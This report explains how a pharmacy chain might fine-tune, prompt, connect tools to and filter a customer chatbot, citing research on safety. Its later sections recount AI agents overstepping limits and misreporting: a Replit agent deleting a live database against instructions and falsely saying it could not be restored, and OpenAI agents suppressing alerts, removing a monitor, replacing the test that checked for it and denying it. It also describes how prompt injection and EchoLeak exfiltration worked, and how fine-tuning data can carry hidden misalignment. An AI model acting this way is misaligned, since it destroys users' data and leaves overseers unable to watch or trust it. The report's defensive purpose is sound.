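Other teams have produced the same effect with bad medical advice, which makes it a possible concern for a pharmacy's chats. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* found it in three model families, down to models with 0.5 billion parameters and adapters of rank 1, the smallest possible, so choosing a small adapter does not prevent it. But most of these experiments used artificial data made to be wrong throughout. In one follow-up that Betley and colleagues describe, wrong answers written by people also caused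 broad misalignment, but it was closely associated with incoherent output. A set of mostly correct staff replies probably carries a much smaller risk, though no experiment described here measured that case.

One explanation is that the training strengthens a villainous persona the model had already learned from its original data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested this by blocking a small set of internal directions throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random set of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the same directions to an untouched model produced misalignment. This is strong causal evidence for the models tested, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause of such broad effects as contested.

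### What data screening can miss

Removing harmful examples from the training data is worthwhile, but it can't replace testing the trained model. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Text generated by another model needs particular care. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model write lists of numbers, removed those with bad associations such as 666, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model could become misaligned too. This seems to happen only when both models have the same base model.

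Mixing in good data may hide a problem without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed the flawed code with ordinary helpful answers. Even when 90% of the data was flawed code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. But when they asked for answers in a format that resembled code, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% flawed code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was recipes for poisonous fish dishes. The model answered a question about boredom on a road trip normally, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the road trip was changed to a fishing trip. They also found that GPT-4.1 trained on the "educational" flawed code misbehaved when a question contained cues from the training prompts, which makes Betley and colleagues' control less reassuring.

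Replacing bad training examples with clean ones can make misalignment worse. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on answers that gamed a marking scheme, always under an unusual system prompt. The model then gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt, about the same as before training. When they replaced 80% of the training set with clean examples under a normal prompt, the rate under the unusual prompt rose to 15.7%, while the rate under the normal prompt did not change.

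The proposed explanation is that the task and the unusual prompt always occur together in the bad data, so training on that data alone can't separate their effects. Adding clean examples of the same task lets the model tie the bad behaviour to the prompt. The experiments used small models and deliberately constructed data. Still, the pharmacy chain can't check each batch of chats separately and assume that the combined set is safe. Its tests also need some prompts that look like the chats.

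### Comparing the model before and after

A sound comparison starts before any training:

1. Screen the data. The chain removes personal details, wrong or outdated advice, and replies in which staff gave help they should have refused. It keeps replies in which staff declined and called a pharmacist, because they show the model when to stop. When Qi and colleagues ran three moderation tools over 100 harmful answers in 2023, the tools flagged between 17 and 27 of them, while GPT-4, working from a written policy, flagged all the harmful examples. A strong general model plus a human check of a sample is probably the better screen.
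2. Test the original model and write down the largest acceptable change. The system prompt and settings must be the same in both rounds, since a different prompt can shift the score by itself.
3. Fine-tune, and keep the original weights and a record of the data and settings.
4. Run the same tests on the new version. They should include harmful requests, both plain and in the style of the training chats, and open questions that ask for nothing harmful, which may reveal emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also reports capability and coherence, for good reason: a model that has become worse at everything can look safer because its harmful answers are useless.
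5. Ask legitimate questions that sound risky, such as how many paracetamol tablets are dangerous. New refusals here matter as well. A customer who has taken too many needs an answer.
6. Decide whether to release the model, retrain it or give up on fine-tuning. Every retrained version goes through steps 4 and 5 again.

Another language model usually grades the answers, and its reliability depends on what it is asked to judge. Cao and colleagues' two judge models agreed on 98.7% of the adapters' answers when deciding whether a model had complied. Clinical harm is harder to judge. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), the judge model and clinicians agreed on 88.8% of a sample of answers to patients. At that rate, they would disagree on 56 answers in 500, so a pharmacist should read every answer the judge labels harmful and a sample of the rest.

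### What hosted fine-tuning services check

Hosted fine-tuning services do some of this checking for their customers. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes an automatic test of each new model in 13 categories, including self-harm instructions, illicit acts and advice that violates OpenAI's policies. If too many answers in one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model. It also tells customers to run tests suited to their own use. Microsoft screens the training data first and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. It then tests the finished model before the customer can deploy it.

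These checks are useful but coarse. A model could become several times more compliant and still pass, because the checks apply a pass mark instead of comparing it with the original model. Their categories are also too general to catch specific errors such as a wrong dose. The supplier can also change the test. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that a dataset that had passed later failed with identical settings. A reply said that OpenAI had issued an update to prevent a recurrence. This is one anecdote, but it gives customers a reason to keep their own results.

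OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, and since July 2, 2026 it has turned away organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. It scheduled its Evals platform, where customers could run their own tests, to shut down on November 30. Microsoft still offered fine-tuning on its Foundry platform in February 2026, according to its *Beyond the Prompt* (2026).

### The pharmacy's result

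Suppose that the chain gives both versions 500 harmful prompts (every figure for the chain here is invented). The original model gives a harmful answer to 10 of them and the fine-tuned model to 45. The failure rate has risen from 2% to 9%, or 7 percentage points. A different set of 500 prompts would have given a somewhat different number, and a 95% interval allows for that:

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n],

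where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and n is the number of prompts. With 0.02, 0.09 and 500, the result is 7 points plus or minus 2.8, or about 4 to 10. With only 100 prompts and the same percentages, the interval would run from about 1 to 13, too wide to be much use. The formula treats the two rounds as independent. Because the chain used the same prompts twice, it could also count how many changed from pass to fail and from fail to pass. If all 10 of the old failures still fail, the interval narrows to about 5 to 9.

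The interval applies only to this one file of weights. A number called the seed controls random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Cao and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset with three seeds, and the compliance rates differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined the same problem with 150 fine-tuned checkpoints. If the chain retrains next month on the same chats, it has to test the new file because the 7-point figure may no longer hold.

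The chain also asks 500 legitimate medicine questions. The original model refused 30 and the new one refuses 15, so customers get more of the help they should have. On the two measures that Gupta and Tanwisuth used for system prompts, d′ (how well the model separates unsafe from safe requests) falls from 3.61 to 3.22, and c (its reluctance to refuse) rises from −0.25 to 0.27. The new model separates the two kinds of request a little less well, but it has mainly become more willing to answer both, which is roughly what one would expect from Cao and colleagues' probes.

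If one in a thousand of the chain's million monthly messages resembles the test prompts, a rise of 7 points means about 70 more harmful answers a month before any filtering, with a range of roughly 40 to 100. The chief pharmacist had set the limit at a rise of 2 points. The whole interval, roughly 4 to 10 points, is above that limit, so the chain does not release the model.

### Repairing the damage or avoiding it

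The easiest remedy is to add safety examples, which pair harmful requests with good refusals, to the training data. When Qi and colleagues added 250 of them to the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of harmful responses after fine-tuning fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. It was 19.7% with 500 examples and 22.1% with 1,000, all far above the 5.5% before fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues report better results on newer models, where a few safety examples could restore refusals. That makes sense if the model can still detect harmful requests and only the link between detection and refusal needs repair.

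The chief pharmacist's list of barred topics would be a good starting point for writing such examples. The chain would then have to rerun the legitimate questions, because the new model may refuse too much. It should also test the model on prompts that were not used in training, including some in the style of the chats. Dubiński and colleagues gave models trained on flawed code up to 10,000 further examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could then pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled code.

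The chain can also limit how far the weights move by using an adapter, a lower learning rate or less data. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, adapters did less damage than full fine-tuning, but still did a lot. Guo and colleagues found that this protection weakens as the training set grows, which is a concern if the chain trains on all 50 million tokens of its chats. It may not need them all, since OpenAI recommends starting with 50 well-made examples and reconsidering the task or prompt if they bring no improvement. Stopping the training early looks less promising, because much of the damage happens near the start.

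More specialised methods are designed to protect refusals directly. *RefusalGuard* preserves the model's internal structure behind refusals during training. It kept more refusals than an ordinary adapter but had slightly lower accuracy on the task. *DataShield* (2026) filters out harmless-looking training examples that would degrade safety. Someone at the chain would have to build such a method into its training software and check that it works on pharmacy chats.

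The chain could instead leave the weights alone and use a system prompt with a few sample replies, which can teach a style. Retrieval already supplies the facts about medicines. The extra text costs money on every request, and OpenAI lists shorter prompts among the advantages of fine-tuning. If the sample replies took up 1,000 tokens, a million messages a month would add a billion input tokens, 20 times the size of the training set. But the chain would save the cost of training and retesting each new version, and it would be running the weights that the lab tested. It should probably have tried a prompt first, since it only wants fine-tuning to make the assistant sound like its staff.

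## Connecting the model to instructions, documents and tools

A company can change how its product behaves without changing the model's weights, by editing the system prompt, adding documents or connecting a tool. Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots at Singapore's government technology agency, and argue in *Measuring What Matters* that companies should test the assembled application because each added component can change its safety. The system prompt, documents and text from tools all reach the model in the same long input. Training teaches the model to treat some parts of that input as more authoritative than others, but the way it computes doesn't keep them separate.

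### How a model learns whose instructions count

A system prompt is useful only if the model follows it when a customer asks for something else, so model developers train models to rank instructions by source. On OpenAI's hosted models, OpenAI writes the top-ranked system message, and the application developer's instructions rank second. The pharmacy chain runs an open-weights model and writes the system message itself, so its instructions rank highest.

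Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI, give an exact rule. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that source i allows, counting from the highest-ranked source down. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that overlap contains any response, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if it is empty.

The model follows a lower-ranked instruction unless it conflicts with a higher-ranked one. If the chain's prompt limits the assistant to questions about medicines and a customer asks for a reply in Spanish, the model can follow both instructions. If she asks for tax advice, it can't, so it follows the prompt.

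To train this behaviour, the researchers wrote tasks with a high-priority rule that a short program can check, such as never revealing a certain PIN. Another model, without safety guardrails, writes lower-priority messages designed to make the trained model break the rule, tests them and revises them. The trained model earns a reward when the program confirms it kept the rule. Some tasks include a request that looks forbidden but is allowed, such as one for a password that is explicitly not confidential, and refusing it counts as a failure. When the researchers left those tasks out, the model refused harmless requests far more often.

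The training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score across 16 tests of conflicting instructions from 84.1% to 94.1%. When the system prompt contained a safety policy, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. Gupta and Tanwisuth's results suggested that a prompt does little to help a model tell unsafe requests from safe ones, so this improvement probably comes from the training. The model did slightly worse in ordinary conversation, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

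The researchers then paid 127 people to attack the models and let them refine their attempts. The bounty for each combination of model and task was usually $510, shared among those who succeeded. Attackers succeeded in 36.2% of their assignments against the original GPT-5-Mini, 11.7% against the retrained model, and 7.1% when a second copy of the retrained model checked each reply. They made 52 attempts per assignment on average against the retrained model, so a single attempt rarely worked, but people using a public chatbot can also try repeatedly unless the company limits them.

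### What a prompt can enforce

A prompt works well for instructions where an occasional lapse is tolerable, such as those on tone, language, scope and when the assistant should send a customer to a pharmacist. A prompt is a poor place for a rule that must never fail. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes models that internally give the user's request more weight than a conflicting system instruction. OpenAI found that its models were worse at retaining instructions during long tasks, although further training improved this.

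Secrets in a prompt aren't secure either. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) reports a contest in which that share of models leaked secrets from their system prompts. The chain should assume that any customer can read its system prompt, and keep passwords, internal discount codes and other people's data out of it.

Each small pharmacy that buys access to the assistant may want its own rules, ranked below the chain's but above the customer's instructions. According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), developers train models on fewer than five levels of authority, and it is unclear whether the models can handle more. If the chain pastes a small pharmacy's text into its own system message, the model may give both sets of rules the same authority. It is safer for the chain to write all the rules and let the small pharmacy fill in only fixed fields, such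 as its name and opening hours.

Developers often try to strengthen a prompt by repeating the ranking in it. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested such prompts and found no clear benefit. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues tested reminders and several other additions. Some made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. On the retrained model, small gains in robustness came with larger losses in ability, and some additions reduced both.

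The chain has another reason for caution. It found that fine-tuning weakened its model's refusals, and fine-tuning might also weaken the model's ranking of instructions, so the tests before and after fine-tuning should include cases where a customer's request conflicts with the prompt.

### Sixteen hours of Grok

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Late on July 7, 2025, an update to the software around the model put old instructions back into use. By the next day Grok was posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, sometimes unprompted, and calling itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

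xAI's engineers ran experiments on the instructions to find the lines responsible. One line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone and context of a post, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. None of these lines asked for hate speech. But when the posts in a thread were extremist, matching their tone meant producing more of the same, and xAI concluded that the instructions had led Grok to put earlier posts in the thread ahead of responding responsibly.

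Musk put more emphasis on the underlying model. On July 12 he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* was sceptical of the company's account and traced the affair to Musk's efforts to build his own politics into the chatbot. These explanations are compatible, because a few lines in a system prompt can bring out something a model learned in training. A different model given the same lines might only have been rude.

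It was also the second such incident in a few months. In May 2025, Grok repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to the system prompt (Michigan Public, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). Companies should treat a prompt edit like a code change, with a named author, a second reviewer, a test run and a quick way to restore the previous version. At the pharmacy, the chief pharmacist should review any line about medicines.

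Soon afterwards, the newly released Grok 4 failed in a different way. According to an xAI statement quoted by Willison (2025), the model had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. The immediate cause was a bad document the model had retrieved, not its instructions, and xAI responded by changing the prompt again.

### Safe documents and unsafe answers

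In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested whether a model is safer when it answers from a carefully chosen collection of documents than when it answers from memory. They put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). With RAG, a search program picked the five paragraphs from English Wikipedia most relevant to each question, and they prompted the model to answer only from those. A classifier, Llama Guard 2, judged whether each answer was safe.

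Eight of the 11 models behaved markedly less safely with retrieval. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the model became vulnerable in all 16 categories of harm, up from seven. The researchers also checked each set of five retrieved paragraphs and counted it as unsafe if two AI judges agreed that at least one paragraph was harmful. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers in each situation.

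| Model | No retrieval | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |

Unsafe documents led to unsafe answers more often than safe documents did, but only 5.3% of the retrieved sets were unsafe. For Llama-3-8B, the overall rate of unsafe answers is 0.947 × 7.9 + 0.053 × 31.5, or about 9.2%, and answers given with safe documents account for 7.5 of those percentage points. Removing every harmful paragraph from the collection would therefore have prevented less than a fifth of the unsafe answers. Gemma's good result is misleading, because the model used documents poorly and refused 22% of a set of harmless questions.

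An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers and found two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use, such as turning a paragraph about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on using GPS to evade pursuit. At other times it added dangerous details from its own training, even though the prompt told it to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training did not cover summarising sources, so the model's tendency to refuse doesn't carry over to that task. A single retrieved paragraph could noticeably change the model's behaviour, and more paragraphs tended to make it worse.

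A follow-up study, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), narrows the claim by using documents chosen by the researchers instead of a search program. It gave five small open models 346 harmful questions with no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, or random harmless documents. Every model produced the most harm when the documents included the answer. Random documents led to the least harm, so longer input alone is not the cause. On-topic documents without the answer clearly raised harm only in Qwen-2.5-7B, while Gemma, Llama and Ministral stayed near or below their rates with no documents.

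The experiments used different models, questions and judges, so the disagreement over safe documents may have several causes. Some of An and colleagues' "safe" paragraphs probably also contained facts that help with a harmful request, as the one about GPS did. According to both papers, a model that scores well on safety without retrieval may not score well with it.

A pharmacy's documents normally contain the answers to some harmful questions. Medicine leaflets describe overdoses and dangerous combinations because patients need to know about them, but the same sentences could answer someone who intends self-harm. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found a worrying rise in harmful answers about suicide and self-harm from Ministral and Qwen when the documents contained the information. The pharmacy chain can't delete the warnings from its leaflets, but it can repeat its 500 harmful prompts with the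 leaflet search switched on, and have the server send messages that show signs of self-harm to a pharmacist before the search runs.

### When text becomes a command

Retrieval also gives strangers a way to influence the model. In a prompt injection, someone places text where the model will read it, and the model treats that text as an instruction. The attacker needs no access to the product. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model may do so.

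Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a form on a website. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it takes in one sequence of tokens and predicts the next, whoever wrote them. Training the model to prefer some sources, or marking the untrusted parts, makes an injection less likely to work but does not rule it out. David C therefore thinks that developers may never be able to stop prompt injection completely.

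A program also can't always recognise an injection from the text alone. In an example from *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), the same email is just information in one conversation but amounts to a request to share confidential project details in another. Lists of forbidden phrases work badly because an attacker can keep rewording an attack. Classifiers that screen for injections help, but they miss some.

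Newer models resist these attacks much better. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions and 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive in outside content such as a web page. If each indirect attempt had an independent 2.87% chance of success, 24 attempts would give an attacker about an even chance of succeeding at least once. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent and a skilled attacker learns from failures. Results on a fixed set of attacks can also overstate a model's resistance. The model retrained by Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues scored 100% on OpenAI's internal set of injections but 91% on a public test.

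Training agents on more prompt injections can make them easier to hijack, according to research that Mirko Zorz (2026) reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. Zorz warned that a large collection of injections may contain one attack many times over. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a foundation that publishes software security guidance, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

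EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, meant that an injection could leak a company's confidential data. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email and company files. Researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could exploit this by sending an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, the search could bring that email into the model's input alongside confidential files. The instructions made the model put some of the confidential text into the web address of an image in its reply. The employee's software then fetched the image automatically, which sent the text to the attacker. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before the disclosure in June 2025 and said it knew of no affected customers.

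Copilot already had a classifier for injections and a filter for outside links, and the attack got past both. The product combined private data, text from strangers and a way to send information out. If any one of these had been missing, this attack would have failed. The pharmacy's app can remove the last of these by displaying the model's replies as plain text and adding links only from its own fixed list.

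### Damage without an attacker

An agent can also do harm when nobody is attacking it. Reed and colleagues distinguish the goal, which the user sets, from the means, which the agent chooses. A user who approves a goal hasn't approved every step towards it, and may not have foreseen some of them.

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes, but it ran commands that deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin was able to restore it. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would keep development databases separate from live ones and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Lemkin's instruction had existed only as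 text in the conversation, and the agent's credentials still allowed it to delete the database.

In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which agents at the company weakened the monitoring meant to catch misbehaviour. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) gives the fullest account. In one case, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to collect employee feedback from Slack without posting anything there. When the safety monitor stalled, the agent at first reasoned that the ban on posting did not cover automatic safety alerts, and a second agent working under it agreed. The main agent then reversed its position and ordered the alerts suppressed, and the second agent emptied the recipient lists. The monitor kept recording findings, but no human received an alert.

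In the other case, a user asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to copy part of a program from a reference version. The agent had an explicit instruction never to disable the monitor. When it passed the job to another agent, it weakened the instruction to monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference code, and both agents treated that as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced the test that checked that the monitor was present with one that required it to be absent. When the user asked directly, the agent denied removing it.

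OpenAI says this may be a "benign" kind of over-persistence, but that it doesn't have a satisfying explanation yet (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). Neither run stopped automatically. OpenAI has since specifically instructed the automatic reviewer of its coding agents to block attempts to disable monitoring, and plans to shut down any kind of workload that can't be shown to have adequate monitoring.

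A more careful model makes such cases rarer. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was still one of the two models in the October report. Ordinary text from outside can also override a user's instruction, even when its writer meant no harm. IT Brief New Zealand describes an OpenAI agent that was told to report its results only in Slack but followed the public instructions of the benchmark it was working on.

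In both October cases, the agents had permission to change how they were monitored. If other staff had controlled the alert lists and the test, the agents could have misread their instructions in the same way without changing anything.

### Design rules and what they cost

If a company can't guarantee what the model will generate, it has to limit what the output can do. David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that has more authority than the person asking and can be tricked into using that authority on their behalf. David C recommends relying mainly on safeguards in ordinary software, which gives the same result every time, and choosing another technology if the remaining risk is too high.

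| Rule | In the pharmacy (invented) | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege: give the model only the access its job needs | The tool can reorder an existing prescription and do nothing else | Customers must phone to change a delivery address |
| Keep untrusted text away from the power to act | A model that reads emails from clinics has no tools | Staff must enter the resulting orders themselves |
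| Enforce limits in ordinary code | The server rejects quantities above the prescription | Unusual but legitimate orders wait |
| Ask the user to confirm | The customer taps a button to approve the order | An extra step each time |
| Make actions reversible | The server holds each order for 30 minutes | Urgent orders take longer |

Requiring confirmation is the rule companies most easily overuse. Reed and colleagues warn that people who approve an AI's suggestions may stop exercising their own judgement and approve them automatically. A customer will probably read one confirmation request a month, but an office worker probably won't read forty a day. Companies should therefore require confirmation only for actions that cost money, send out private data or are hard to undo.

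David C recommends that when a model reads untrusted text, its privileges should drop to those of the person the text came from, a principle taken from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. For example, if a stranger is not allowed to order medicines from the chain, a model that has just read a stranger's email should not be allowed to either. The Record notes that the proposal came with an admission that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

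Researchers have looked for designs that give up less. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, describes one called CaMeL. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model reads the untrusted text, for example to extract a date from an email, but can't call any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool call against written rules. An injected sentence can still corrupt the extracted date, but it can't add a new step to the program.

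On AgentDojo, a test in which agents handle tasks such as email, banking and travel booking, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That is a small loss in performance in exchange for a guarantee. But someone has to write and maintain the rules, and the guarantee covers actions but not the truth of what the model writes, so a malicious document could still make a summary false.

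Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, described six simpler patterns in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025). All six are designed so that untrusted text a model has read cannot trigger an action with serious consequences. In one, the model only picks an action from a fixed list and never sees the result. In another, it commits to a plan before it reads any untrusted text. The paper works through case studies but does not measure the patterns on a common test, so CaMeL's figures are a poor guide to their effect on performance.

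### Building the refill tool

The chain's refill tool is simple enough to need none of the more elaborate designs. All the details and figures here are invented. A refill goes through these steps:

1. The model generates a call with the name of a medicine and a quantity. The tool has no field for the customer's identity. The server takes that from her login session, so she can't get someone else's medicine by persuading the model that she is someone else.
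2. The server checks that the medicine is on one of her active prescriptions, that the quantity is no more than the doctor prescribed, and that at least 21 days have passed since her last 28-day supply.
3. If any check fails, the server sends the request to a pharmacist, who sees the prescription record and the customer's own words, not just a summary from the model. Only the pharmacist can approve an exception.
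4. The app shows her the medicine, strength, quantity and price, taken from the server's records. She approves the order with a button. Typing "yes" in the chat has no effect, because the model would have to interpret it.
5. The server holds the order for 30 minutes, during which she can cancel it, and then sends it to the shop.

The limits are in code that the model cannot edit, and the model has no access to the log. This also makes the tool easy to test, because an engineer can send the server thousands of improper calls without running the model and check that every one fails.

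Suppose someone tampers with a leaflet so that the model requests ten boxes of sleeping tablets. The server finds either no matching prescription or one for a single box, so the request goes to a pharmacist. If the tampering makes the model request one of the customer's other medicines in the right quantity, the checks pass, but the confirmation screen shows her the wrong name. If she misses it, the shop's usual check at collection may still catch the mistake. The worst likely result is an unwanted box of a medicine her doctor has already prescribed.

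The limits take up pharmacists' time. If customers ask for 40,000 refills a month and 3% fail a check, pharmacists review 1,200 requests, which takes 40 hours at two minutes each. If tighter checks stopped 15%, pharmacists would have 6,000 requests to review. That would take 200 hours, more than one full-time pharmacist works in a month, and because most of the requests would be harmless, pharmacists would soon approve them by habit. The chief pharmacist could have the code allow early refills of low-risk creams and reserve the reviews for medicines that are dangerous in excess.

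None of these checks covers the customer's other question, whether she could take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets. Many such tablets can harm the kidneys when combined with ibuprofen, but the model answers her in text, so there is no tool call for the server to refuse.

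## Adding filters and human review

The pharmacy's server can block an improper refill, but it can't evaluate a written answer about ibuprofen. The chain therefore needs safety filters on both the messages sent to the model and the model's replies.

### From a written policy to an action

To build a filter, a company first writes a policy that lists the kinds of text it wants to catch, with examples of each. A classifier then scores every message in each category, usually from 0 to 1. When a score passes the company's threshold for that category, the software blocks the text, rewrites it, redirects the conversation or sends the message to a human reviewer.

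Goh and colleagues, who wrote such a policy for government chatbots in Singapore, advise splitting a category only where its parts need different treatment, such as a warning for discriminatory language and an immediate ban for hate speech. Part of the pharmacy's policy might look like this (the entries are invented).

| Category | Example | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Medical emergency | A customer has taken too many tablets | Show emergency instructions and alert the duty pharmacist |
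| Risk of suicide | A customer writes that she wants to die | Show the crisis reply and offer a pharmacist at once |
| Unsupported dose | The model's reply gives a dose that is in none of the retrieved leaflets | Withhold the reply and send the question to a pharmacist |
| Child's dose | A parent gives no age or weight | Ask for both before answering |
| Abuse | A customer threatens staff | Warn, then suspend the account |

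A lower threshold makes the filter catch more harmful messages but also flag more harmless ones. Developers commonly set it at 0.5. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) found in *SEA-SafeguardBench* that this is often a poor choice. Meta's Llama Guard 3 filter and Google's ShieldGemma struck their best balance at thresholds of about 0.1.

A score of 0.99 also doesn't mean that a message is 99% likely to be harmful. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose models as filters and found all of them overconfident. The usual correction converts each score to log-odds and divides it by a constant, which the developer fits on labelled examples. The best constants ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and at 9.0 a score of 0.99 becomes about 0.62. The correction makes thresholds easier to interpret, but it leaves the messages in the same order, so it doesn't make a classifier better at separating harmful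 messages from harmless ones.

### Word lists, classifiers and models that read the policy

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. It costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result every time, but it ignores context. Meta warns that a word may be sexually suggestive in one conversation and a medical term in another. If a pharmacy's filter blocked the word "overdose", it would also block questions about how to avoid one.

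OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the usual way to train a classifier. People label thousands of texts according to a policy, and the classifier learns to reproduce the labels without seeing the policy itself. It runs quickly, but the developer has to retrain it whenever the policy changes. Llama Guard 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard come already trained on fixed categories. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a third label, "controversial", for text that some companies would allow and others wouldn't, and a version that checks a reply token by token while the model generates it. Llama Guard 4 is larger than the pharmacy's assistant, with 12 billion parameters, but *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that a compact classifier can compete with filters 23 to 90 times its size.

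OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy and the text to check as input, and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The chief pharmacist could therefore change the filter within a day by editing a sentence of the policy. But OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the models had to apply several policies at once. The smaller model got every label right for 43.6% of the texts, and the larger for 46.3%.

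Outside tests suggest that a company gains mainly flexibility from such a model. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports an F1 score of 90.5 for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard on its policy-checking tasks, and 90.3 for Gemma 4, an ordinary model with no special training as a filter. F1 combines the share of harmful texts that a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are right, and 100 is perfect. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained filters from the same base model with and without written reasoning, and found that the reasoning did not improve accuracy. Na adds that current tests may be too easy for reasoning to make a difference.

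### How well current filters work

Published accuracy figures depend heavily on the kind of text tested. The table combines two sets of results that use different measures. For general prompts, Tasawong and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises a filter's performance over all thresholds. For medical prompts, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured F1 in *ExpGuard*. Both scales run to 100, but scores on the two scales aren't comparable.

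| Filter | General prompts, English | General prompts, seven Southeast Asian languages | Medical prompts, English (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 93.9 | 90.4 | 69.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 92.6 | 84.6 | not tested |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 94.1 | 90.6 | not tested |
| OpenAI Moderation | 88.0 | 78.3 | 1.0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 80.0 | 74.5 | 21.7 |
| Google Model Armor | 79.1 | 72.5 | not tested |

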